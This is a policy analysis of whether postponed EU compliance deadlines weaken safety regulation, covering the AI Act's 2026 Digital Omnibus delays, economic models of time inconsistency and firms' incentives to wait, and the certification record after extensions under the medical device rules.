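# Do postponed compliance deadlines weaken safety regulation? Evidence from EU law, applied to AI

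## How EU compliance dates work and what the AI Act postponed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or medical equipment. Most companies that sell high-risk systems expected to start meeting those requirements in August 2026. In July 2026, days before the deadline, the EU postponed it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has moved compliance dates many times before, including in its laws on medical devices and deforestation. Those cases offer some evidence on whether extra time leaves firms and regulators better prepared, or mostly leads to further delay and weaker rules. Understanding that evidence requires telling apart the several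 dates in an EU law, which people often confuse.

### From adoption to enforcement

The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that binds directly in every member state, as EUR-Lex's *Regulation* explains. The European Commission proposes the text. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on it, and their presidents sign it. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the law then appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and enters into force on the day it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. According to European Sources Online, Parliament voted on the AI Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It followed the default rule and entered into force twenty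 days after publication, on 1 August 2024.

On that day almost nothing changed for anyone selling AI, because entry into force means only that the law exists. Its duties become binding later, on the date of application, and the time in between is the transition period. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) makes the same distinction for aviation rules in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, where it says that a rule in force has legal effects but need not be mandatory yet.

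Firms and regulators both use the transition period to prepare. The *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023), the drafting manual shared by Parliament, the Council and the Commission, explains that deferring application lets new public bodies start work at once and lets the Commission consult them on the detailed measures. It also tells drafters to set a definite date. It warns against wording under which a provision takes effect once the Commission has "ascertained" that some condition holds, because the date then can't be determined in advance. The Commission's first proposal for postponing the high-risk rules came close to this by tying the dates to the readiness of technical standards. With a fixed date, the duty binds even if preparations run late, unless Parliament and the Council pass another law in time.

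The date of application also determines how the law treats products already on sale. Under the amended Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that reached the market before that date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sold even one copy before the date can go on selling the same type and model without a new certificate. Providers and deployers (the companies and agencies that use the systems) must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed, but the exemption for systems sold to private buyers has no end date.

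Because of this legacy exemption, postponing the date by sixteen months also exempts products that first go on sale during those months. A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without ever meeting the requirements. How much this matters depends on how often developers redesign their systems. AI products change faster than hip implants, so they may lose the exemption quickly, but the exemption also gives developers a reason not to redesign them.

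Enforcement can start later still. The Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, eighteen months later. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, handles it for some systems, including those that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

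### What standards and notified bodies do

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve, but not how to engineer it. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, for example, cover bias, robustness, accuracy, security and transparency, but developers still have to work out how much testing for bias is enough. European standardisation bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to supply such details. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the matching requirement.

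A firm can comply without a harmonised standard. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) treats these standards as one way among others to show conformity. But without a standard, the firm must make its own case that it meets the legal requirements, and authorities in different countries may judge that case differently.

Notified bodies are organisations, often private testing companies, that a member state designates to check and certify products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, a notified body may assess only the kinds of AI system its designation covers, and a list of codes defines that scope. One set of codes identifies the relevant product law or type of biometric system, and another identifies the underlying technology, such as image or text processing. The EU published this list only in July 2026, although the Act's section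 on notified bodies had applied since August 2025.

The two shortages make each other worse. Some product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems, or "common specifications", which the Commission can write as a substitute. If neither is available, the manufacturer has to use a notified body. If no notified body can take on that type of AI, the manufacturer cannot lawfully sell the product, even if it is safe.

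The shortage of certifiers affects some high-risk systems far more than others. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, and an AI system that serves as a safety component under one of those laws may well need outside certification. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, assesses its own compliance, so missing standards can cause it problems but a shortage of certifiers does not.

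### What moved in July 2026

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split the AI part from the rest and fast-tracked it so the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. The resulting law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

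Sources differ on when the law was adopted. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, states that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. Parliament's published text (2026) also gives 16 June. The presidents signed the law on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July. The legislators invoked urgency to bring it into force three days later, on 27 July, six days before the original deadline of 2 August.

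The table compares the new dates with the original ones, which SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces.

| Duty | Original date of application | Date after the amendment | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | none |
| High-risk systems, Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
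| High-risk systems, Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | none |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | did not exist | 2 December 2026 | new |

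The marking duty requires providers of generative AI to make their systems' output recognisable as artificial. Its four-month grace period has already run out. The grace period never covered the Act's other transparency duties. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that providers of systems that interact directly with people, and those who use AI to make deepfakes, got no deferral. The duties on general-purpose models also kept their August 2025 date.

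Parliament and the Council give their reasons for the postponements in the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. They say they postponed the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities were running late. They argue that these delays together jeopardised the start of the rules and threatened to add costs that outweighed the benefits of keeping the original date. For the marking duty, they wanted to give providers time to adapt without disrupting the market. Parliament's announcement of the political deal in May, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, also cites preventing legal uncertainty.

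The recitals' account of the delays is accurate, at least for standards, since the standardisation bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one AI standard by October 2026. The legislators mention a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they attribute it to the missing standards and institutions and do not argue that the requirements were too strict. If that account is complete, the reason for delay ends once the standards and authorities are in place. The account doesn't explain well why regulated products, which depend most on certifiers, got twelve extra months while sensitive uses, which mostly need no certifier, got sixteen. Sensitive uses most likely got more time because their Annex III deadline was about to arrive, while the Annex I deadline for regulated products was still a year off.

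The postponement set no conditions for firms, so a provider that had done nothing received the same extra time as one that had been preparing for two years. Under a conditional extension, by contrast, a firm gets more time only if it has taken a stated step, such as applying for certification.

The Commission, by contrast, must issue guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules bind. Certifiers that already work under the product laws may assess high-risk AI for now if they meet certain requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals say that the Commission "should" have the supporting measures ready in due time, "to avoid further delays". Recitals are not binding, however, and if the measures are late, the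 Regulation neither postpones the dates automatically nor rules out another postponement.

### What would count as weakening

Parliament and the Council insist in the recitals that the amendments leave the level of protection intact. Somebody who wanted the rules in August 2026 could reply that sixteen months with no protection is less protection. Both can be right, because "weaken" can refer to the content of a rule or to the time people spend without it. Four separate questions make the word testable:

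1. Did the duty eventually apply?
2. Did legislators narrow it before it applied?
3. Were firms and certifiers readier on the new date than on the old one?
4. Did harm occur in the interval that the duty would probably have prevented?

If a postponed rule never applied or was narrowed, the rule itself got weaker. The delay was meant to improve readiness, and its downside was any harm it caused.

A postponed duty should count as applied only once it binds firms. A renewed promise that it will is not enough, so a second postponement leaves open whether the duty will apply. For high-risk AI, the earliest this can be settled is 2 December 2027.

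Narrowing takes more judgement, as the Digital Omnibus shows, because it changed the AI Act's content as well as its dates. An AI feature that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts as a "safety component" of a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The European Parliament and Council describe this as a clarification. White & Case tell their clients that it narrows the high-risk category and may justify treating some systems as not high-risk. The change does narrow the Act, though probably only modestly, given the exception for dangerous failures. The Omnibus also reduces the information that providers must enter in the EU's public database when they conclude that their Annex III systems pose no significant risk.

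Machinery is harder to classify. The Omnibus removes AI in machines from direct coverage by the high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If those requirements apply on time and are as strong as the AI Act's, little will change except which law provides the protection. The Commission has a similar power to set aside individual AI Act requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. The effect of both changes depends on texts that the Commission has yet to write.

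The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. Under the new version, companies need only take measures to support that understanding. This weakened the duty, but the change does not belong in this count because the duty had applied since February 2025, and the count is evidence only of what happens to duties before they apply.

Some amendments strengthened the Act. The Omnibus added the bans on sexual imagery and gave the AI Office power to enter business premises and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The July 2026 amendments that narrowed the Act came in the same law as the new dates, so the extra time cannot have produced them. Both may stem from the same political pressure. If legislators narrow a duty after postponing it but before it applies, that is better evidence that delay encourages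 them to weaken the rules.

Readiness can be measured by counting certificates, designated bodies and published standards, if those counts exist for both the original and the postponed date. An improvement between the two dates proves little by itself, because readiness usually increases with time, and a firm that hears of a postponement may stop preparing. A comparison with a deadline that was not postponed is stronger evidence.

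Harm is the hardest to measure, because the postponed law is often the one that would have produced the records. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the provisions that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed. On a plain reading, the reporting duty therefore applies to no systems before December 2027. We could learn very little from an absence of reported incidents before then, but a good deal from a well-documented injury.

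### Which precedents concern safety

Of the earlier postponements, only the one for medical devices concerns a safety rule in the strict sense, where a faulty product can injure or kill the person who relies on it. For cosmetics, the EU postponed a ban on selling products tested on animals. The ban was part of a consumer safety law and was delayed because alternative safety tests were lacking, but the ban itself protected animals. The deforestation rules are environmental, and sustainability reporting covers what companies disclose to investors and the public. The other two cases are financial. One involves stricter identity checks for online payments, which protect customers from fraud, and the other involves the central clearing of derivatives, which is meant to stop one firm's default from spreading to others.

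These differences matter most for the question about harm. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment and a company can publish a late report, but a death from a defective implant is irreversible and a felled forest takes decades to grow back. The cases also differ in who checks compliance. Notified bodies assess medical devices, as they will much of the AI in regulated products, so the medical device case can help show whether certifiers catch up when they get more time. Companies preparing sustainability reports face no comparable outside check.

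High-risk AI does not fit clearly into either group. Annex I systems raise the same worry as medical devices, and some are medical devices. Most of Annex III concerns a different kind of harm, such as a faulty tool rejecting an applicant or a claimant wrongly losing a benefit. None of the six precedents closely matches this kind of harm.

Evidence about how legislators behave probably carries over to AI better. Much the same institutions decide whether to keep, delay again or cut back a postponed duty, whatever it protects, so the deforestation and reporting cases can inform a forecast for AI even though they contain no evidence about injuries. They still call for some caution, because the date moved in all six cases, and changes of date attract attention while the many EU rules that took effect on schedule are much less documented.

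## What economic theory predicts when a deadline moves

A postponement gives firms more time, but it also changes what they believe about the next deadline. People who favour postponing usually emphasise the extra time, while critics usually point out that a firm has less reason to prepare if it expects the date to move again.

### Why more time can help

Hurried compliance tends to cost more. Andrew Kleit, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, built this into a model of regulation in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988). In the model, a firm meets a standard partly by investing in advance and partly by making last-minute changes. Each gets more expensive the more the firm does of it, and last-minute changes generally cost more to begin with. Doing some of both is cheapest, and a firm that leaves everything to the end pays far more. Kleit had carmakers in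 mind. With years to go, they can design more efficient engines, but just before the deadline they can only change which cars they sell. Similarly, the maker of a CV-screening tool can collect better training data if it has a year, but in the last month it may have to withdraw the product.

Notified bodies, which certify products, can also run out of capacity. Suppose 600 manufacturers need certificates and the notified bodies can issue 200 a year. If the deadline is two years away, 200 manufacturers will have to stop selling even if every application is perfect. A third year gives the notified bodies time to certify all 600, if manufacturers apply at a steady pace. If most of them wait for the last few months, the queue will be just as long before the new deadline.

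A developer that designs its bias tests before the harmonised standard exists may have to redo them once the standard appears. The public gains little from the first round of tests if the developer has to discard them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act postponement, it warned that missing standards could raise compliance costs significantly.

### Why firms may not believe the new date

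The classic argument against relenting comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The paper is mostly about inflation and tax policy, but its simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there. But once the houses exist, it is better to pay for dams than to let them flood. People can foresee this, so unless the law forbids building, they build and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

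In their two-period model, *x*₁ is what people do now and π₂ is what the government does later. For a compliance deadline, *x*₁ is how much firms prepare and π₂ is whether the legislature keeps the date. On the eve of the deadline, *x*₁ is already fixed. If few firms are ready, postponing may be the best choice available, and choosing it isn't short-sighted. But firms decided how much to prepare partly by guessing whether the date would hold, and a legislature that decides only on the eve ignores the effect of that guess.

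Kydland and Prescott identify two exceptions. Deciding at the last minute does no harm if people's earlier behaviour does not depend on the policy they expect, or if that behaviour does not affect social welfare. Defenders of the July 2026 postponement argue something close to the first exception. If firms could not prepare because there were no standards, postponing the deadline did not reward them for waiting. This is a good argument for work that depends on the standards, such as choosing a test for bias, but a poor one for work a developer could have started anyway, such as listing its high-risk systems or recording how it trained them.

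Kleit applied the problem to rules that require investment before they take effect. In 1975 Congress set US fuel economy standards for cars from 1978 onwards. Carmakers asked for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the affected model years began. But when Congress required pollution controls in the 1970s, carmakers won some delay and then installed them. Kleit wanted to explain how governments sometimes do get firms to comply.

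In his model, a regulatory agency always wants to enforce the standard. The executive would rather relax it if firms are unready, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency, and the firm doesn't know whether this is the case. If the executive grants relief once, the firm learns that relief is available and doesn't invest in advance the next time. An executive who would like to relent may therefore refuse, to protect the next deadline. But if the firm has done very little, the executive grants relief anyway, because the immediate savings outweigh the later damage.

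In this model, relief means a lower standard, which the executive sets at whatever the firm has already achieved plus a reasonable amount of last-minute work. A firm that is sure of relief therefore gains nothing by starting early.

EU procedure provides some of the resistance that the agency provides in Kleit's model, because only a new law can move a fixed date. *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation*, the published version of Kleit's paper, likewise finds that administrative procedure can reduce the problem. But the Digital Omnibus went from proposal to publication in about eight months, so firms have now seen how quickly the EU can change a deadline. The firm in Kleit's model would conclude that relief is certain next time, which seems too strong, because a legislature that postponed a deadline when standards were missing might not do so once they exist.

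### The value of waiting

Firms can have good reason to delay compliance even if nobody is trying to manipulate the legislature. A firm can't recover most of what it spends on compliance if the duty is later removed, and by waiting it may learn whether it needs to spend the money.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected profit of $386 in today's money. Waiting is worth $86 more because the firm avoids the loss it would make if it built now and the price fell.

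Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the income it would lose by waiting is then worth more than the information it would gain. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed this approach at book length in *Investment under uncertainty*. Pindyck concludes that, for governments that want firms to invest, stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates.

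The value of waiting is also part of the case for postponement, because a firm that waits for a standard learns how to comply and may then comply better. But waiting for a vote on whether the rule will apply doesn't help the people the rule protects, since the firm learns only whether it has to comply.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm can prepare early at a cost of 100 or late, in a hurry, at a cost of 140. It thinks the deadline will move with probability *p*. If it waits, it will find out whether the deadline has moved while it can still prepare late.

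First, suppose the legislature drops the duty when it moves the deadline. A firm that waits pays 140 if the date holds and nothing if it moves, so its expected cost is 140(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the date moves. Preparing early costs 100, which is cheaper only if *p* is below about 0.29, so a firm that sees a one-in-three chance of the date moving will wait.

Now suppose the duty survives but applies later. The firm can then prepare at a normal pace at a cost of 95 in today's money, which is roughly the value of 100 paid sixteen months from now at 4% interest. The expected cost of waiting is 140(1 − *p*) + 95*p*, or 140 − 45*p*, so the firm prepares early as long as *p* is below about 0.89.

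At *p* = 0.5, the firm that expects the duty to disappear waits, because its expected cost of waiting is only 70. The firm that expects only a delay spends the 100 now, because waiting would cost it 117.5.

Real firms will often expect something in between. The table also includes cases where moving the deadline creates some chance that the duty never applies.

| What the firm expects if the deadline moves | Expected cost of waiting | Prepares early if *p* is below |
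|---|---|---|
| The duty applies later, unchanged | 140 − 45*p* | 0.89 |
| One chance in four that the duty is dropped | 140 − 68.75*p* | 0.58 |
| One chance in two that the duty is dropped | 140 − 92.5*p* | 0.43 |
| The duty is certainly dropped | 140(1 − *p*) | 0.29 |

A narrower duty has the same effect as a chance of no duty. If the firm expects legislators to remove half the work, the numbers in the third row apply.

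Expecting a rule to be narrowed deters a firm from preparing far more than expecting it to be delayed. A firm that waits saves the full cost of compliance if the requirement is abolished, but only the cost of hurrying and a little interest if it is delayed. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the AI Act as well as delaying it, so a firm could reasonably suspect that a second postponement would narrow it further.

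The thresholds depend on illustrative numbers. If missing standards add 20 in corrections to early work, preparing early costs 120. The firm that expects only a delay then prepares early only if *p* is at most 0.44, instead of 0.89, and the firm that expects abolition does so only if *p* is at most 0.14. Publishing the standards can therefore lead firms to prepare earlier even if they become no more confident about the date.

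### When everyone waits for everyone else

So far *p* has been fixed, but it probably depends on how many firms are ready. Legislators can enforce a deadline when only a few firms are late, but this is much harder when enforcement would empty the market.

Suppose the chance of postponement, *p*, rises evenly from 0.1 if every firm prepares to 0.8 if none does. Firms that expect a moved deadline to mean no duty prepare only if *p* is below 0.29. Each of these firms therefore does best to prepare if all the others prepare and to wait if all the others wait, so either outcome sustains itself. A firm switches from preparing to waiting when it expects a little over a quarter of the others to wait.

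This can happen without lobbying or regulatory capture, just because each firm forecasts what the others will do. Firms may also delay deliberately. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer model firms that refuse to invest to force the regulator to abandon the rule. They find that an emissions tax may not solve the problem but tradeable permits can. The likely reason is that a firm that has cut its pollution can sell permits to firms that haven't, so cutting pollution is most profitable when other firms have not done so. The AI Act's high-risk rules contain nothing similar.

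If firms expect only a delay, everyone waiting is no longer a stable outcome. Even at *p* = 0.8, each firm does better by preparing, because *p* is below its threshold of 0.89. As firms start to prepare, *p* falls, which makes preparing even more attractive.

If every firm waits, certifiers will be overwhelmed near the deadline, and late preparation may cost 200 instead of 140. That gives a firm more reason to start early, but it also makes legislators more likely to step in.

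Certifiers face a similar decision. A notified body has to hire and train AI assessors before it earns fees from their work, and it loses what it spent if the duty is dropped. If certifiers put off hiring because they expect a postponement, they can help cause the shortage of assessors that later justifies postponing. The theory explains less well why standardisation bodies and national governments were late with their work under the AI Act, since neither would have saved compliance costs by waiting.

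The Commission originally proposed linking the dates to the readiness of standards. That link would have reduced the risk of duties arriving before the standards, but it would also have written some of this dependence into law, because a firm's deadline would have depended on how fast other people worked. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the final text replaced this mechanism with fixed delays. Fixed dates remove the legal link, but slow work on standards could still create political pressure for another delay.

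### How a conditional extension changes the sums

Suppose a firm must complete 30 of the 100 units of work to qualify for a conditional extension, for example by applying to a certifier and preparing the application documents. A firm that has done nothing must meet the original deadline at a cost of 140, whether or not other firms get more time. Doing nothing is therefore a bad choice at any value of *p*, provided the duty remains in force.

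The firm may still do the minimum. Once it has taken the step, it faces the same choice over the remaining 70, with the same thresholds. A condition's effect depends on how much real work the step requires. If firms can qualify by filling in a form, many will do only that.

Attaching a condition to an extension does not help if firms expect the duty to be repealed, because they would then not need the extension. The condition affects early preparation only if firms know about it, or at least expect it, before the original deadline. If legislators announce it at the last minute, it can influence only what firms do afterwards.

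Legislators also have to be willing to enforce the condition. A threat to refuse extra time is credible when only a few firms have ignored an easy requirement, but if half the market has missed it, legislators will again face pressure to relent. The EU attached conditions to its extensions for medical devices, so this prediction can be checked against what happened there.

### What firms have done under uncertainty

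The best tests come from American power plants, which have to make large, irreversible investments to meet pollution rules. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced sulphur dioxide limits for the eastern states that would start in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule shouldn't cover them. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared coal plants in those three states with plants elsewhere under the same rule.

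Plants in the three states were less likely to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust gas. They relied more on cleaner coal and emissions permits, which they could stop buying if they won, and cut their emissions by less. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas, and plants in Florida and Texas then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty raised compliance costs by $252 million. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule at the same time, but they probably affected all the states about equally.

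Firms' confidence that a rule will be enforced can change quickly, as it did with a later rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) estimates that plant owners put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015. It infers these beliefs from whether owners installed controls, closed down or carried on, compared with plants in states whose own rules were in little doubt. In the worked example, a 43% chance of enforcement corresponds to a *p* of 0.57, well above the 0.29 at which a firm stops preparing for a duty it might escape.

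Their other main result is that settling the question in 2012 would have raised expected profits by $1.39 billion but also increased pollution. Many plants were close to closing, and doubt about the rule helped reduce pollution by driving some of them out. Suppose a plant expects to earn $50 million and faces a 50% chance of having to install $200 million of equipment. If it must decide before the court rules, it closes. If the court rules first, it closes only if the ruling requires the equipment. Similarly, a company might withdraw a barely profitable high-risk AI product because it can't tell what the rules will require. That would reduce risk, but the products that stay on the market could still be unsafe.

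These studies concern doubt about whether a duty would apply at all, so they bear more on the 0.29 threshold than on the 0.89 one, and are weaker evidence about a duty that everybody expects to arrive late. Research by Fabrizio, which Dorsey summarises, is more relevant to reputation. She found that renewable energy mandates increased investment on average, but by significantly less in US states that had reversed regulation before, which suggests that firms there took the earlier reversals into account.

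Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies sometimes invest despite uncertainty, to secure resources ahead of competitors, use resources they already have, or relieve outside pressure. In the worked example, if early preparation brings the firm 15 in new business, its net cost falls to 85, and the threshold for a duty it might escape rises from 0.29 to 0.39. A hospital or bank that insists on compliant AI before the law requires it could have this effect on its suppliers.

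Chen found that investors in American wind farms built early instead of waiting, and bunched their projects just before a tax credit expired, because they could not be sure that Congress would extend it. An investor who missed the date could lose the subsidy, whereas a firm that misses a compliance deadline may find that it no longer has to comply. Like the expiring tax credit, a conditional extension gives firms something to lose by being late, so it should produce a similar rush before the qualifying date.

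### Telling the two accounts apart

A rise in readiness between the two dates isn't enough to tell the accounts apart, because many of the firms that wait will also comply at the last moment if the new date holds. The following observations could distinguish them.

| What to observe | If firms use the time to prepare | If firms expect to escape or be let off again |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to certifiers | Keep coming at a steady or rising pace | Slow after the announcement, then bunch near the new date |
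| Firms under a conditional extension | Carry on working after the qualifying step | Take the step and stop |
| The new deadline | Holds once standards and certifiers are available | Moves again even though they are available |
| Preparation for the same legislators' next deadline | Starts as early as before | Starts later |

Another test is how often legislators narrow a duty after postponing it. If they often do, firms that wait are reasonably predicting that the duty will shrink. If they rarely do, the example implies that most firms should keep preparing, and a postponement should do little damage to readiness.

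A second postponement is harder to interpret if standards are still missing, because the people writing them may have needed more time than the first extension allowed. The postponement is much stronger evidence of lost credibility if the standards have been available for a year and firms still haven't applied for certificates.

The start date of a comparison also matters. For the AI Act, a comparison that starts in July 2026 would miss any firm that stopped preparing when the Commission published its proposal in November 2025.

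## Certification records: medical devices after repeated extensions

Medical devices allow a direct check of several of these predictions. The EU moved their compliance deadlines four times in four years and attached conditions to the biggest extension. It has also counted applications and certificates throughout.

### The scandals behind the rules

For several years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women around the world. Some metal-on-metal hip joints and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. In *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), the European Commission attributes these failures to causes including insufficient clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting by manufacturers.

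In 2017 Parliament and the Council replaced the old directives with two regulations. One covers medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers, and the other covers in vitro diagnostics, or tests on samples such as blood. Both require stronger clinical evidence and stricter control of notified bodies.

Old approvals do not carry over, so a manufacturer whose hip implant has been on sale for fifteen years needs a new certificate for it. A notified body needs a new designation before it can issue that certificate.

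### Four changes of date

| Year of change | What moved | Old date | New date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Application of the device rules | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| 2022 | Transition for existing diagnostics | 26 May 2022, or 26 May 2024 for tests with an old certificate | 26 May 2025 to 26 May 2027, by risk | The pandemic and a lack of readiness |
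| 2023 | Transition for existing devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 or 2028, by risk | Too few notified bodies, unprepared manufacturers |
| 2024 | Transition for existing diagnostics, again | 26 May 2025 to 26 May 2027 | 31 December 2027, 2028 or 2029, by risk | Risk of shortages |

Only the 2020 change moved a date of application. New devices have had to meet the new rules since May 2021, and new diagnostics since May 2022. The later changes gave more time to "legacy" products, which manufacturers were already selling lawfully under the old directives. These products must follow the new incident-reporting rules, but they can stay on sale without the new certificate until their transition ends.

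The 2020 postponement is the easiest to defend because hospitals and authorities were dealing with a pandemic and manufacturers were trying to supply ventilators and masks. By 2023 the main problem was the certification system. When the European Commission proposed the device extension in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, 21,376 certificates issued under the old rules would expire, most of them in the last five months. If they kept issuing new certificates at the same rate, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024.

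In December 2022, national authorities agreed on a stopgap, a common way to use their market surveillance powers when an old certificate expired before the new one was ready. The Commission considered this unsustainable for so many certificates. Notified bodies thought they could finish the whole transition by December 2027, which became the new deadline for the riskiest devices.

The 2023 law extended the deadlines only under certain conditions. By 26 May 2024 a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body and have a quality management system in place that met the new rules, meaning documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. By 26 September 2024 it had to sign a written agreement with the notified body. A manufacturer that missed these dates lost the extra time. The device also had to remain safe and keep essentially the same design and purpose. The 2022 extension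 for diagnostics set no application deadline, but the 2024 one did.

The 2023 law also abolished the "sell-off" deadline, after which distributors would have had to stop selling legacy products still in the supply chain. The Commission wanted to prevent the disposal of safe devices that had not yet reached a user. Without the deadline, an implant that its manufacturer supplies to a distributor in December 2027 may legally reach a patient years later without a new certificate. This exemption is narrower than the AI Act's legacy exemption, which also covers new copies of legacy systems, because device stock runs out and sterile products expire.

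### What happened to certificates and certifiers

The Commission has surveyed notified bodies since 2021, and an outside research team has run the surveys for it since 2023. The latest results run to the end of February 2026 and appear in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The table's figures for applications, certificates and refusals are running totals and cover medical devices but not diagnostics.

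| End of month | Applications | Certificates | Refusals | Bodies that found most files complete | Notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 232 | 10 of 32 | 36 |
| October 2023 | 17,941 | 5,599 | 510 | 10 of 39 | 41 |
| February 2024 | 20,704 | 6,978 | 638 | 10 of 43 | 45 |
| June 2024 | 26,497 | 8,900 | 834 | 11 of 49 | 50 |
| October 2024 | 28,512 | 10,497 | 853 | 13 of 50 | 51 |
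| June 2025 | 29,439 | 14,831 | 1,115 | 19 of 50 | 51 |
| October 2025 | 31,864 | 17,507 | 918 | 14 of 51 | 52 |
| February 2026 | 31,902 | 18,010 | 989 | 14 of 52 | 53 |

Refusals appear to fall in late 2025, and the last row barely rises, because a few notified bodies changed how they count. The final column includes one body that handles only diagnostics.

The ninefold increase in certificates over a little more than three years overstates how many products have moved to the new rules, because only 9,664 of the roughly 18,000 certificates were first-time certificates. The others are presumably renewals and amended versions. The applications also include 9,724 requests to change certificates that manufacturers already held.

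The total number of first-time certificates has grown by about 200 a month since October 2024. If that continues, it will be near 17,000 at the end of 2028. In its evaluation, the European Commission counts 25,034 certificates under the old directives. One new certificate may replace several old ones, and manufacturers retire some products anyway, so the gap of about 8,000 certificates doesn't mean that 8,000 products will disappear. But nobody knows how much of the gap consists of devices that patients still need. By October 2024, the Commission's figure for new certificates was 10,554, less than half the number under the directives, although the Commission describes the two numbers as comparable.

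The shortage of certifiers eased. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from the notified bodies' trade association, lists 18 designated bodies in 2020, 36 in 2022 and 50 in 2024. The extension probably didn't cause this growth, since designation takes 1,041 days on average, according to the Commission. At that pace, a body designated in mid-2024 would have applied in 2021, well before anyone proposed the extension. Twenty-six applications for designation were already in progress in January 2023. The extension mattered because it gave these bodies time to start work before the old certificates ran out.

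Governments caused part of the original bottleneck. According to the evaluation, the two longest steps in designation involve only the applicant and its national authority. Checking on site that the applicant has corrected its shortcomings takes a median of 245 days. After the joint team of national and Commission experts has given its opinion, the authority typically takes 197 days to decide. Designation has since become faster, and the most recent body designated for devices took 745 days.

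Notified bodies now rarely turn manufacturers away for lack of capacity. In the February 2026 survey, only 30 of the 524 reasons they gave for refusing applications concerned their own resources. The most common reasons were that the product fell outside what the body could certify or that the application was incomplete. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that some notified bodies cut staff because their workload had fallen.

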